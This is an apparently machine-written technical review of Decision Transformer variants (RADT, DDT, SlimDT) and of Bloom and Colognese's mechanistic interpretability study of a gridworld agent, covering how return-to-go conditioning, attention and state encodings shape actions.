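In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on ant-medium-replay, which contains recordings of a simulated four-legged robot whose returns vary widely. They ran 100 episodes at each of several targets and plotted the average return-to-go at every step. If a policy achieves its target exactly, the return-to-go ends at zero. In these runs it fell in a nearly straight line and finished far below zero for every target. The robot kept earning reward at about the same rate even after it had reached the target.

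Tanaka and colleagues averaged the first layer's attention scores from the current state token to each token in the window. They found that most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to returns. Attention scores sum to one, so any weight on states and actions leaves less for returns. They concluded that the return information nearly vanishes as it passes through the network.

RADT, an alternative to the standard Decision Transformer, takes the returns out of the main sequence, so self-attention processes only states and actions. Two added modules then bring the returns back in.

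The Sequence Return Aligner (SeqRA) is a second attention stage in which the queries come from states and actions, but all the keys and values come from returns. Its scores also sum to one, but over return tokens alone. If x is the vector at a state or action token and z is the weighted sum of what it reads from the returns, the new vector is

x + (1 + λ) ⊙ z, with λ = W[z; x] + c,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and [z; x] joins the two vectors end to end. W and c start at zero, so at first the module simply adds z to x. Training then adjusts how much each coordinate of z counts.

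The Stepwise Return Aligner (StepRA) uses no attention. It takes the return from the same timestep and uses it to rescale and shift the state or action vector:

(1 + γ(R)) ⊙ norm(x) + β(R).

Two small networks compute γ and β from the return token, and norm(x) is x after normalisation. RADT applies StepRA after self-attention, after SeqRA and after the MLP, so the return acts on the state token several times in every layer.

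Tanaka and colleagues measured the absolute gap between requested and achieved returns at seven targets, spread evenly between the bottom 5 per cent and the top 5 per cent of recorded returns. They rescaled the returns in each dataset so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. On twelve locomotion datasets, the average error was 19.5 for the Decision Transformer and 10.8 for RADT. On four Atari games, it was 67.2 for the Decision Transformer and 21.0 for RADT.

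The paper's introduction puts these error reductions at 54.9 per cent on locomotion and 34.4 per cent on Atari, but its results section gives 44.6 and 65.5 per cent. The tabulated errors imply reductions of about 45 and 69 per cent, so the introduction probably gives the share of the error that remained. Much of the Atari gain comes from Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error was 184 with a standard error of 137. Without Qbert, the Atari reduction is about 49 per cent.

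Removing parts of RADT helps explain why it works. The table shows errors on the four medium-replay datasets as a fraction of the Decision Transformer's error.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADT | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| StepRA only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| SeqRA only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| SeqRA only, without λ | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

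SeqRA without λ processes the returns in a separate attention stage, where state tokens cannot take any of the weight, yet 74 to 99 per cent of the error remains. StepRA, which has no attention, removes 41 to 81 per cent of the error. Too little attention to the returns therefore cannot fully explain the error on these tasks, and how the network combines the return with the state seems to matter more. Attention matters more on Atari, where SeqRA alone did at least as well as StepRA alone in all four games.

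The data also matter. On some datasets the Decision Transformer earned the same return whatever the target, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the most common returns in the recordings. A new architecture can't make up for returns that the recordings barely contain. On halfcheetah-medium, where the recorded returns are very unevenly distributed, RADT's error was 36.3, against 36.9 for the Decision Transformer.

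*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* independently re-tests RADT and the Decision Transformer with the official code for both. RADT had the lower error on eight of nine locomotion datasets, averaging 14.4 across those eight against the Decision Transformer's 20.2. On the ninth, halfcheetah-medium-replay, RADT's error was 50.2 against the Decision Transformer's 30.9, which brought the overall averages to 18.6 and 21.4. Tanaka and colleagues report an error of only 1.8 for RADT on that dataset.

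The choice of targets probably explains most of this contrast. Tanaka and colleagues used targets within the range of common recorded returns, while the re-test used targets up to expert level, far above what a half-trained agent usually earns. An error of 50 is what a policy would get if it scored about 9 out of 100 regardless of the target, so RADT's performance probably collapses at many of the high targets. Making a network respond more strongly to the return may also strengthen its response to returns it never saw in training.

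### Past returns as a record of past rewards

RADT uses the whole sequence of returns-to-go, but *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that only the latest one is needed. The latest return-to-go specifies the future return that the user wants. The earlier ones add only the past rewards, which are the differences between successive returns-to-go. For example, a window with returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 1 contains the same information as a latest return-to-go of 1 and past rewards of 0 and 2.

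The next step concerns what an agent needs to know about the past. When it sees only part of the environment, the relevant summary is its belief state, the probability of each possible situation given what it has observed and done. The standard formula updates these probabilities from actions and observations, and rewards do not appear in it. If the belief state contains everything relevant to the decision, past rewards add nothing, and the policy simplifies to

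π(a_t | all returns, observations, actions) = π(a_t | R_t, observations, actions).

The Decoupled Decision Transformer (DDT) implements this simpler policy. The transformer processes only observations and actions. DDT then takes the output vector x at the current observation and applies adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN):

(1 + γ(R_t)) ⊙ norm(x) + β(R_t).

DDT's adaLN module has the same form as StepRA, but DDT applies it only once, at the end. A single linear layer turns R_t into 128 scaling factors and 128 shifts, which are applied to the vector of the current observation, and an MLP then produces the action. Adding a second layer to the adaLN module lowered the score on hopper-medium from 99.4 to 90.3. The paper's main figure and its description of the code use the current observation, but its algorithm listing uses the latest action instead. Using the observation makes sense, because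 the latest action does not exist until the network has predicted it.

In this design, the return enters after the last attention layer, so changing the target return while keeping the history fixed cannot alter which past observations the network attends to. The change affects the action only through one set of scaling factors and shifts, which is useful for interpretability.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, DDT averaged 82.6 and the Decision Transformer averaged 75.0. Almost half of the total gain came from hopper-medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On the other eight datasets, gains ranged from 0.5 to 10.7 points.

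The paper presents this as evidence that redundant returns harm the Decision Transformer, but one of its own experiments suggests they do little damage. A "blocked" version kept the ordinary architecture and masked every return token except the latest. It averaged 75.3, a gain of less than half a point, and its score on individual datasets changed by between −0.7 and +1.5. The old returns therefore seem unnecessary for high scores on these tasks, as the theory predicts, but most of DDT's advantage must come from something other than removing them. AdaLN is the obvious candidate.

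The paper also offers attention maps as an explanation. Averaged over the first 1,000 steps of play in Hopper and HalfCheetah, the Decision Transformer's attention was scattered across the window, while DDT's was concentrated on recent steps. The current state is enough to choose the best action in these environments, so the paper treats concentrated attention as the ideal. However, it reports no experiment that tests whether forcing the Decision Transformer's attention onto recent steps improves its score. Older steps can also help identify which recorded policy was acting, even if they are irrelevant to the best action.

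In the simplified version of 2048, the ordinary, blocked and decoupled models all scored 0.93. There are no rewards until the player creates a 128 tile, so the old return tokens are copies of the latest one and contain no past rewards to recover. The result therefore shows that DDT works with discrete actions and a random environment, but it cannot show whether past rewards are informative. The ordinary model's score is much higher than the 0.57 that Paster and colleagues reported with the same dataset. The DDT experiments always took the most probable action, which might account for some of the difference.

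### Injecting the return before or after the transformer

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea behind DDT into a design called SlimDT. Eight of the nine researchers also worked on DDT. SlimDT removes the return tokens, which shortens the sequence by a third, and uses a separate module, the injector, to combine returns with states. The injector can act before the transformer, on the encoded states, or after it, on the output vectors. SlimDT saves as much computation as DDT unless the injector has its own attention stage, which raises the number of token pairs from 4K² to 5K² for a window of K steps.

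On locomotion tasks, the best version used adaLN after the transformer, which is essentially DDT. Its nine scores and margins of error are identical to DDT's, although one paper reports four training runs per dataset and the other reports five. These scores should not count as independent confirmation.

The new evidence comes from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, a hammer or a door. Each task has one dataset of human demonstrations and another that mixes those demonstrations with recordings of a policy trained to imitate them.

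| How the return enters | Average before transformer | Average after transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, return as key | 48.3 | 38.8 |
| Cross-attention, return as query | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Concatenation | 45.6 | not reported |

The ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 32.2 on the same six datasets. For concatenation, Wang and colleagues expanded the return into 64 numbers, joined them to the state and encoded the result. Joining the raw return to the state did not work. They found that adaLN failed on Adroit but gave no scores for it.

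SlimDT's headline average of 53.1 overstates its performance because it is computed from the best of eight cross-attention variants on each dataset. The best single variant averages 48.3 and scores 76.6 on the human pen data, below the Decision Transformer's 79.5. More than three quarters of this variant's total gain over the Decision Transformer comes from the two hammer datasets, where it scored 39.1 and 43.1, compared with 3.7 and 3.0.

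That variant also has no causal mask, so during training an early position can read later states from the same window. Those states reveal the effect of the action that the network has to predict. When the model acts, the current position has no later states to read, so part of the training may be on an easier problem.

In both successful forms of cross-attention, the states supply the values. The return only affects the weights the injector uses to mix the state vectors, and none of the return's vector enters the result. In the terms used for ordinary attention heads, the return acts through the QK circuit and not the OV circuit. When Wang and colleagues let the returns supply the values, training did not converge. They suggest that a return contains too little information to serve as the value. But SeqRA also takes its values from returns, and it works. One difference is that SeqRA adds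 the attention output to the state vector, while SlimDT's formula, as written, replaces the state vector with it.

The two papers also disagree about past rewards. DDT depends on the assumption that they add no information about the current situation, while Wang and colleagues argue that a sudden jump in reward can mark an important event that the observations miss. Suppose an agent presses two identical-looking buttons in turn, a hidden switch determines which one gives a reward, and the screen looks the same either way. Only the rewards then show which button works. A model that sees the returns 3, 3, 1 can work out that the second press earned 2, which it couldn't do from the latest return of 1 alone.

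*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* accepts that past rewards can help in such environments, and that they can also help a network learn to distinguish states that look alike but have very different rewards. In both cases it recommends including the reward in the observation instead of giving it a separate token.

Wang and colleagues support their view by noting that rewards change smoothly in the locomotion tasks, where adaLN works well, but jump sharply in Adroit, where it fails. This comparison doesn't isolate the role of past rewards. When adaLN acts before the transformer, each state carries its own return, so the transformer can still recover past rewards by comparing returns at neighbouring steps, yet adaLN failed there too. Concatenation also gives each state only its own return, and it worked. A cleaner test would compare the same injector with and without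 past rewards, but neither paper reports one for Adroit.

High scores are also weak evidence of how the action depends on the return. Wang and colleagues list a single high target for each environment in SlimDT's experiments, such as 12,000 for HalfCheetah and 30,000 for the hammer task. A model could score better at that target and still act the same way when given any other.

### Why low attention does not prove low influence

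A head's effect on the action depends on its OV circuit as well as on its attention scores. If u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit difference, a return token's direct contribution to it, ignoring any later rescaling, is

Σ A · (u · W_O W_V x), summed over all heads in all layers,

where x is the vector at the return token when the head reads it. Suppose a head gives 5 per cent of its weight to the return and 95 per cent to the state. At full weight, the return's vector would raise the logit difference by 40 and the state's by 1. Their actual contributions are 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the token with a twentieth of the attention has about twice the effect.

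High attention to the return token can also overstate the return's influence. If most of what a head reads from that token comes from the fixed offset b, the token makes a large contribution that hardly changes with the return.

The first-layer scores that Tanaka and colleagues examined do not capture several other routes from the return to the action. The state token may receive the return in a later layer, after earlier layers have combined it with the history. Attention may also be spread across many return tokens with almost the same value, so that each score is low but the total is substantial. The return can also change how much weight the other tokens receive, which is the only way it acts in SlimDT's cross-attention injectors.

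Some architectures mix information between tokens before attention. In Q-ALIGN DT, a convolution layer combines each token's query, key and value with those of the five preceding tokens. The state token's value therefore already contains some information about the return, so strong attention to the state token can also pass on return information.

On the ant data, the return-to-go declined in a straight line at every target, which is reasonable evidence that the Decision Transformer responded weakly to it. The claim that low attention caused this weak response remains untested.

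### Changing the return while the history stays fixed

A direct test compares the network's predicted action before and after the researcher adds the same amount g to every return in a recorded window, with the states and past actions unchanged. Averaged over many windows τ, the sensitivity for continuous actions is

S(g) = average of ‖π(τ with returns shifted by g) − π(τ)‖.

For discrete actions, the change in a logit difference or in the action probabilities serves the same purpose.

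The result should be compared with a baseline, such as the average distance between two recorded actions or the change caused by substituting a different state. Low sensitivity can be correct, because if every recorded agent took the same action in some state, a perfectly trained network should take it at any return. The size of g matters because large shifts can create combinations of returns and states that never occurred in training. Early and late steps are worth testing separately, since the history may gradually make the return redundant. Repeating the test with attention to the return tokens blocked in one layer at a time would show where the return information reaches the state token.

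Calibration curves are a less direct measure because they come from whole episodes. A slight change in one action leads to a different state, and the differences can build up over hundreds of steps. Very different actions can also earn the same return, so the curve can be flat even when the network is responding to the return-to-go.

None of the experiments with RADT, DDT or SlimDT includes this test. The closest procedure is Q-ALIGN DT's training penalty, but it compares a critic's estimates of the actions' values rather than the actions themselves. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* mainly reports scores, calibration errors and running speeds, not how much the action changes.

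The shifts that Q-ALIGN DT applies to the returns are also very large. On HalfCheetah, it draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15,000, while returns in that environment span only about 12,400, so many of the shifted returns are impossible to earn. Small shifts helped much less. On halfcheetah-medium, a standard deviation of 500 raised the score only from 42.8 without the penalty to 43.3, while 1,000 raised it to 66.7.

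Researchers have run the direct test on much smaller networks, including Bloom and Colognese's one-layer gridworld model and the memory-game model that Bloom studied.

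## Which components use the return: a one-layer gridworld model

In a network with one attention layer and one timestep of input, the return can reach the action only through that layer's heads, so a researcher can test the heads one at a time. Bloom and Colognese did this in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, with an agent that walks around a small grid. Bloom regards this early work on a toy model as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

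### The game and the recordings

The game, Dynamic Obstacles, comes from Minigrid, a Python package of gridworlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It has to reach a green goal square in the corner of a walled grid while blue balls move randomly. Walking into a wall or a ball ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward that shrinks with the time taken, so a return of 1 is impossible, and Bloom requested 0.90 instead. Episodes that last 300 steps end with a reward of 0. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area, in which it always occupies the middle of the bottom row and faces up.

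Bloom saved the trajectories that an agent produced while it was learning through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Sampling from agents of deliberately varied skill would have been better, but saving the training runs was quicker. The resulting return labels were very uneven. Many episodes ended at −1, 0 or a high positive return, few at a low positive return, and none between −1 and 0.

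### A model small enough to take apart

Bloom trained Decision Transformers with zero, one or two layers, two or four heads, widths of 32, 64 or 128, and windows of one, three or nine timesteps. The model that most reliably performed well had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a window of one timestep. The short window may have done little harm because the PPO agent responded only to the latest observation, according to the documentation for *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. The documentation's example training command for this game specifies an MLP with 256 hidden units and 5,000 epochs, but the analysed model may have had different settings.

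When this model chooses an action, its input consists of two tokens, the return and the state. Apart from constant offsets, its preference for moving forward over turning right is

logit(forward) − logit(right) = u · (s + t + h0 + h1 + m).

Here, s is the state embedding, t is the timestep embedding, h0 and h1 are the outputs of the two heads, and m is the output of the MLP. The vector u is the output map's "forward" direction minus its "right" direction.

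Because Bloom removed layer normalisation, changing one head's output does not rescale the other terms, and each component's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with u. The attention softmax and the MLP are still nonlinear, so the equation shows the size of each contribution but not how the component computed it.

The terms s and t do not depend on the return. Each head divides its attention between only two tokens, the return and the state. The MLP can respond to the return only through the heads' outputs. Replacing both heads' outputs with fixed averages would therefore make the action independent of the return.

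### Three behaviours and an S-shaped curve

Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of target returns to check whether the model followed its return input. The calibration curve was S-shaped. The average return achieved matched the target at −1, at 0 and near 1, but not in between. A low positive target such as 0.3 produced returns closer to 0.8.

Bloom argues that this is good enough for analysis. Targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training, so the model can't be expected to meet them. To earn a low positive return, the agent must reach the goal after a particular number of steps, which is difficult when obstacles keep getting in the way. One reader objected that random delays should average out over many episodes. Bloom agreed that they might with unlimited data, but noted that the recordings contained few low positive returns. Finishing at the wrong time also probably added little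 to the training loss compared with confusing success and failure. The return therefore acts more as a choice among three settings than as a continuous control.

| What is ahead | Return −1 | Return 0 | Return 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| Obstacle | does not avoid | avoids | avoids |
| Goal | avoids | avoids | enters |

The Bayes formula for perfect training predicts most of this table. No recorded agent earned −1 or 0 by entering the goal, so under those labels the probability of doing so should be zero. Walls are the odd case, because the model rarely walks into them even though that is an easy way to earn −1. If recorded agents facing a wall walked into it only 1 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of recorded steps facing a wall carried the label −1, the formula gives a probability of 0.01 / 0.2 = 5 per cent for moving forward, although doing so guarantees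 the requested return. Bloom's explanation is that the numerical encoding of objects made the model avoid walls more strongly than obstacles, and both explanations could be true.

Bloom describes the behaviours as "trigrams", rules that combine a return with some feature of the state to produce an action. For example, a return of −1 with the goal ahead leads to a turn.

### Where the push forward comes from

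The state embedding alone often favours one action. Its dot product with u is large and positive when the agent faces the goal, and changes markedly when a wall is ahead. Bloom therefore associates wall avoidance and goal seeking with the state embedding. This dot product is the same at every return, so another component must outweigh it when the goal is ahead and the return is −1.

The recordings probably explain some of these built-in preferences. The model tends to travel clockwise around the grid, and Bloom suggests that the PPO agent repeated this route after early success with it, which filled the dataset with clockwise trajectories. In terms of the Bayes formula, the preference reflects what the behaviour policy usually did, whatever return followed. Both heads and the MLP contribute to following walls clockwise, as does the state embedding.

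The return embedding also points towards moving forward. Its dot product is about 1.13 with u but only about −0.16 with the direction for right over left. The embedding is linear, so if we ignore its offset, a return of 0.90 gives about 1.0 in favour of forward and a return of −1 gives about −1.1. Bloom takes this to mean that a head encourages forward movement when it reads from the return token.

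That conclusion assumes that the head's OV circuit passes on this part of the embedding roughly unchanged. It depends on u · W_O W_V w, where w is the learned return vector, but 1.13 is the value of u · w.

### What breaks when a component is removed

Bloom replaced the outputs of head 0, head 1 and the MLP, one at a time, with their averages. Replacing them with zeros gave similar results. For each component, the examples below show how the probability of moving forward changed in a single situation.

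| Component removed | Return | What is ahead | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Goal, approached from above | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | Obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | Goal, approached from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

With head 0 removed, the probabilities of turning right and left were 0.24 and 0.28. The logit difference between forward and right was therefore about 0.7, up from a strongly negative value. Part of this change came through the MLP, which normally amplifies what either head writes, so removing head 0 also weakened the MLP's push away from the goal. The same happened with head 1.

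Both heads mainly suppress actions. Head 0 suppresses entering the goal from above at returns of −1 and 0, but does not promote it at positive returns. Head 1 suppresses walking into obstacles at returns of 0 and above, but does not promote it at −1. The tendency to move forward comes largely from the state embedding, and the heads oppose it under certain combinations of return and state. Bloom also reports that obstacle avoidance starts at a return between 0.2 and 0.3, which conflicts with the claim that the model avoids obstacles at 0. The threshold may vary by position.

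The model has different mechanisms for avoiding the same goal, probably because it never has to learn a general idea of the goal. The goal is always in the same corner, so the agent can face it only from above or from the left. These two approaches look like mirror images to the agent, with the nearest side wall on its left when it comes from above and on its right when it comes from the left. A clockwise route arrives from above, so that approach was probably much more common in the recordings.

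Removing the MLP makes the agent enter the goal from the left at a return of −1, which shows that the behaviour depends on the MLP. But the MLP receives the return only through the heads, so at least one head must carry the return information in this situation too, even if its direct contribution to the logits is small. Removing each head in turn while the agent faces the goal from the left, and measuring how the MLP's contribution changes, would help show which heads do this.

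Ablation also doesn't separate a head's response to the return from its response to the state. Patching head 1's activations between returns of 0.90 and −1 could separate them. Bloom listed patching as future work but suspected it would have been overkill for such a small model.

### How head 1 stops the agent at an obstacle

Bloom's most detailed explanation is of obstacle avoidance at a positive return. It starts with head 1's QK circuit, where anything other than an empty square ahead lowers the return token's score, so attention shifts to the state token, the only other token available.

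With this shift, the head passes on less of the return embedding, which weakens a push towards the forward action. It also passes on more of the state token, and its OV circuit lowers the forward logit when certain objects are ahead. The MLP amplifies the combined effect enough to outweigh the state embedding's push towards forward.

Bloom gives the weights for the square directly ahead, so we can check what they imply. Minigrid describes the square with an object code and a colour code, which are 1 and 0 for empty, 2 and 5 for a wall, 6 and 2 for an obstacle, and 8 and 1 for the goal. The QK circuit weights the object code by −0.244 and the colour code by −0.217, and the OV circuit weights them by −0.864 and 0.168. Multiplying each code by its weight and adding the two results gives the following values.

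| What is ahead | Effect on return token's attention logit | Effect on forward logit at full attention to state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty square | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

Suppose, for illustration, that head 1 gives the return token 70 per cent of its attention when the square ahead is empty and 30 per cent when it contains an obstacle. If the head passes on the return embedding unchanged, a return of 0.90 contributes about 1.0 at full attention. Head 1 then contributes 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.44 for the empty square and 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 4.85 = −3.1 for the obstacle. Only 0.4 of the difference of about 3.5 comes from the return's smaller contribution. The rest comes from the inhibition that the head writes from the state token, so on these numbers Bloom's account would hold even if the OV circuit did not preserve the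 return's direction.

The table also fits the division of labour that the ablations suggest. Head 1 has almost the same effect on the forward logit for a wall as for an empty square, so wall avoidance depends on the state embedding. The goal is harder to explain because it produces even more inhibition than an obstacle, yet at a return of 0.90 the agent enters the goal and avoids the obstacle. The state embedding favours the goal, but other squares in the view or the MLP probably also help to overcome head 1. Bloom found that head 1 also lowers the forward logit when objects are in the column to the agent's left, so it responds to more than the square directly ahead.

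### Why the circuit might depend on the return

An account of head 1 should also explain why it stops the agent at 0.90 but not at −1. The linear return embedding suggests one possibility. An obstacle changes the query that head 1 forms at the state token. If Δq is this change, the return token's attention logit changes by

R · (Δq · W_K w) + Δq · W_K (b + t),

where W_K is the head's key matrix and b is the return embedding's offset. Compared with an empty square, an obstacle lowers the logit by about 1.65 in the table above. If Bloom's weights describe the part of the formula multiplied by R, the change is about −1.5 at a return of 0.90 and +1.65 at −1. An obstacle would then draw attention towards the return token when the return is negative, so head 1 would write less inhibition. At a return of 0 this part vanishes, and the avoidance would have to come from the remaining part or from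 the state token's own score.

Bloom does not test this prediction, which comes from the weights. Plotting head 1's attention for the same obstacle at returns of −1, 0 and 0.90 would be a simple check.

The tutorial *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023) gives two other reasons for caution with maps of this kind. One is that the OV circuit leads straight from an input token to the output logits only in a model without an MLP. An MLP after the attention layer breaks this path in two, because its nonlinear activation function sits between its input and output weights. Bloom's OV map follows the direct path around the MLP, so it misses the amplification. At the time of writing, Bloom planned to measure it by comparing the directions that MLP neurons read from with those that the heads write to. The QK circuit does not have this problem, because the model computes attention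 before the MLP.

The other concerns position. The tutorial's model is a small transformer trained to output the largest number in a list. Its QK map looked meaningless without the position embeddings, but with them it clearly showed that larger numbers received more attention. In Bloom's model, the timestep embedding is part of both tokens, so it affects both queries and keys, but the map covers only the observation. The same obstacle could therefore shift attention by a different amount later in an episode.

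### How far the result extends

Bloom found the examples by playing the game in an interactive app that displays the model's activations, analysed them only with linear attribution, and acknowledges that this approach could miss counterexamples. The documentation for *Decision Transformer Interpretability* lists a stricter test, causal scrubbing, as future work. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the proposed explanation is right, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For head 1, this could mean swapping in activations from many positions with an obstacle ahead and the same return.

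The choice of model also makes a clear result more likely. As part of tuning it for interpretability, Bloom kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) would favour general solutions over memorised ones. There was some evidence that the model played well long before it became interpretable, and Bloom suspects that many models perform well without ever developing such tidy internal structure.

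In this game, the goal has a fixed colour and position, and walls always adjoin other walls, so the model can identify the same object in several ways. Bloom proposed moving the goal and varying the obstacles' colours, which would force a model to rely on features that hold more generally.

Bloom reported in the comments on *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that a model with a less awkward state encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. Bloom gave no ablation figures, so it is unclear whether the same behaviours again separated into different heads. Bloom had not expected such strong localisation and saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, from May 2023, Bloom described a larger model trained on a memory task but still had no well-understood circuits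 to report.

Some later work examines attention without intervening on it. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) studies games in which an agent makes several choices at once, and gives each part of the action its own token. In its attention maps, some heads concentrate on individual action tokens, such as the one for attacking. The paper presents this as an advantage for interpretability, since a single token for the whole action would hide such patterns. The maps alone do not establish that those heads affect the next action.

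*From Memories to Maps* (2025) offers a closer parallel to Bloom's brakes in a different type of model. It studies transformers that learn to solve a new task from a record of experience in their input, without being given a target return. In a maze shaped like a branching tree, the best move is usually back towards the root. When the researchers removed the reward information from the input in 50 mazes, the model defaulted to this move everywhere except at the root. They believe it departs from the default only when its layers have accumulated enough evidence for another action. In Bloom's gridworld, the state embedding supplies a similar default, and the heads can override it when the return and the object ahead favour a different action.

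## How states become tokens, and what each encoding distorts

In Bloom and Colognese's gridworld model, the state embedding favours some actions before either attention head has added information about the return. Part of this preference comes from how the researchers encoded the observation as numbers. An encoding can give very different situations similar representations, or similar situations unrelated ones. It also determines which parts of a state an attention head can attend to separately.

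The number of tokens per step varies widely between encodings. HalfCheetah, a simulated robot in the locomotion benchmarks, has a state of 17 numbers and an action of 6 torques. One step would need the following tokens.

| Encoding | Tokens for one step | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Everything fused | one vector for return, state and previous action | 1 |
| Decision Transformer | return, state, action | 3 |
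| One token per action component | return, state, 6 action components | 8 |
| One token per number | 17 for the state, 6 for the action, 1 for the reward | 24 |

Going from 3 to 24 tokens per step multiplies the number of token pairs in attention by 64 if the window covers the same number of steps.

### One vector for the whole state

When a state is a list of measurements, the Decision Transformer passes it through a single linear layer. The embedding of the 17 measurements s1 to s17 is

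e(s) = s1 · w1 + s2 · w2 + … + s17 · w17 + b,

where each w is a learned vector and b is a learned offset. Raising one joint's speed by 0.5 moves the embedding by half of that joint's vector, whatever the other joints are doing. States with similar measurements therefore get similar embeddings. If the vectors have 128 coordinates, there is also enough room to keep all 17 measurements distinct.

An attention head gives the whole state token a single score, so it cannot weight one joint's speed above another joint's angle. Its OV circuit can still extract one measurement from the token if that measurement's vector has a direction of its own. Detecting a combination, such as a foot on the ground while the body leans forward, takes a nonlinear step later in the network.

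For images, the Decision Transformer uses a convolutional encoder, which slides small learned filters across the picture. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* applies one to ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. The encoder compresses each frame from 27,648 numbers (three colour channels of 72 by 128 pixels) to a vector of 128. Because the same filters scan the whole frame, a monster produces much the same response wherever it stands. But the compression loses fine detail, and because attention receives only one vector per frame, a head can attend to the frame in which a monster appears but not to the monster itself.

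Convolutional encoders also complicate attribution. With a linear layer, each input's direct contribution to a logit difference is its value times a fixed weight, but a convolutional encoder applies several layers of filters and nonlinear functions, so one pixel's contribution depends on the others. Bloom suggests in the comments on *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that integrated gradients could handle this by adding up each input's effect as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to its real value.

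### When labels look like amounts

A linear layer makes sense for speeds and angles, where a larger number means more of something, but the numbers in Minigrid are labels whose order has no meaning. Each square has an object code, a colour code and a third number for whether a door is open, closed or locked, according to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, part of the Minigrid documentation. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists lava as object code 9, and red, green, blue and grey as colour codes 0, 1, 2 and 5.

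Bloom initially fed these numbers straight into a linear layer to keep the analysis simple. This encoded an obstacle (6) as three quarters of a goal (8). If the network used only the object number, with a weight of w, an obstacle would add 6w to the preference for moving forward and a goal would add 8w. A negative w would therefore discourage the agent from hitting obstacles, but would discourage it even more from entering the goal.

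The colour number gives the network a way around this. For the square directly ahead, Bloom found that the state embedding's push towards forward over right was

push = 0.27 × object − 0.742 × colour.

| Square ahead | Object | Colour | Calculation | Push forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 − 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.484 | 0.136 |
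| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.742 | 1.42 |

The wall produces by far the strongest response, mainly because grey has the highest colour number. The obstacle gets almost the same value as an empty square, so the inhibition that stops the agent has to come from elsewhere, such as head 1. Bloom calls the calculation "back of envelope", and it covers only one square's direct effect, while many other squares in the view also contribute.

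The encoding allowed a better response. With the object weight at 0.27, any colour weight between −2.16 and −0.81 would have made the obstacle's push negative and kept the goal's positive. The learned weight of −0.742 falls just outside that range. But this solution depends on every obstacle being blue and every goal green. With the learned weights, a grey goal would push the agent away (2.16 − 3.71 = −1.55). Red lava, which ends the episode in other Minigrid games, would get 2.43, a stronger push forward than the green goal's. Neither object appeared in training, so nothing in training favoured weights that handle them correctly.

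Early versions of the model avoided obstacles but also tried to avoid the goal, which Bloom attributes to the numbering. The agent enters the goal only on the last step of a successful episode. If the episode has 20 steps, that is 5 per cent of the training examples, so the network had few chances to learn that 8 (the goal) should have the opposite effect from 6 (an obstacle). Bloom fixed the problem by over-sampling the final steps of trajectories, which made errors at the goal count for more during training. Bloom thinks a one-hot encoding would probably have made this unnecessary, although over-sampling also speeds up training on Minigrid tasks in general.

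Over-sampling final steps teaches the network to take actions that end the episode more often than the recorded agents did. Suppose that, among recorded steps with the goal ahead and a high return, the agent moved forward in 60, ending the episode, and turned in 40, which did not end it. If training samples final steps three times as often, the training data contains 180 forward moves for every 40 turns, and a perfectly trained network's probability of moving forward rises from 60 to about 82 per cent. Similarly, at a return of −1, the network learns to hit obstacles more often than the recorded agents did.

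One-hot encoding removes the false ordering by giving each category its own 0/1 input with its own weight, so an obstacle and a goal can have unrelated effects. The Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation* lists a wrapper for this encoding. With 11 object types, 6 colours and 3 door states, each square needs 20 inputs instead of 3, so the agent's 7-by-7 view needs 980 instead of 147.

It is less clear how much of the gridworld model's behaviour came from the numbering. Bloom claims that the encoding strongly affected the algorithm and caused some of the poor calibration at positive returns. But a later model with a better encoding gave mostly similar results, although Bloom published no data on it. The table of weights shows how the numbering shaped one part of the network, but the broader division between avoiding walls, obstacles and the goal probably does not depend on it.

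### One token for every number

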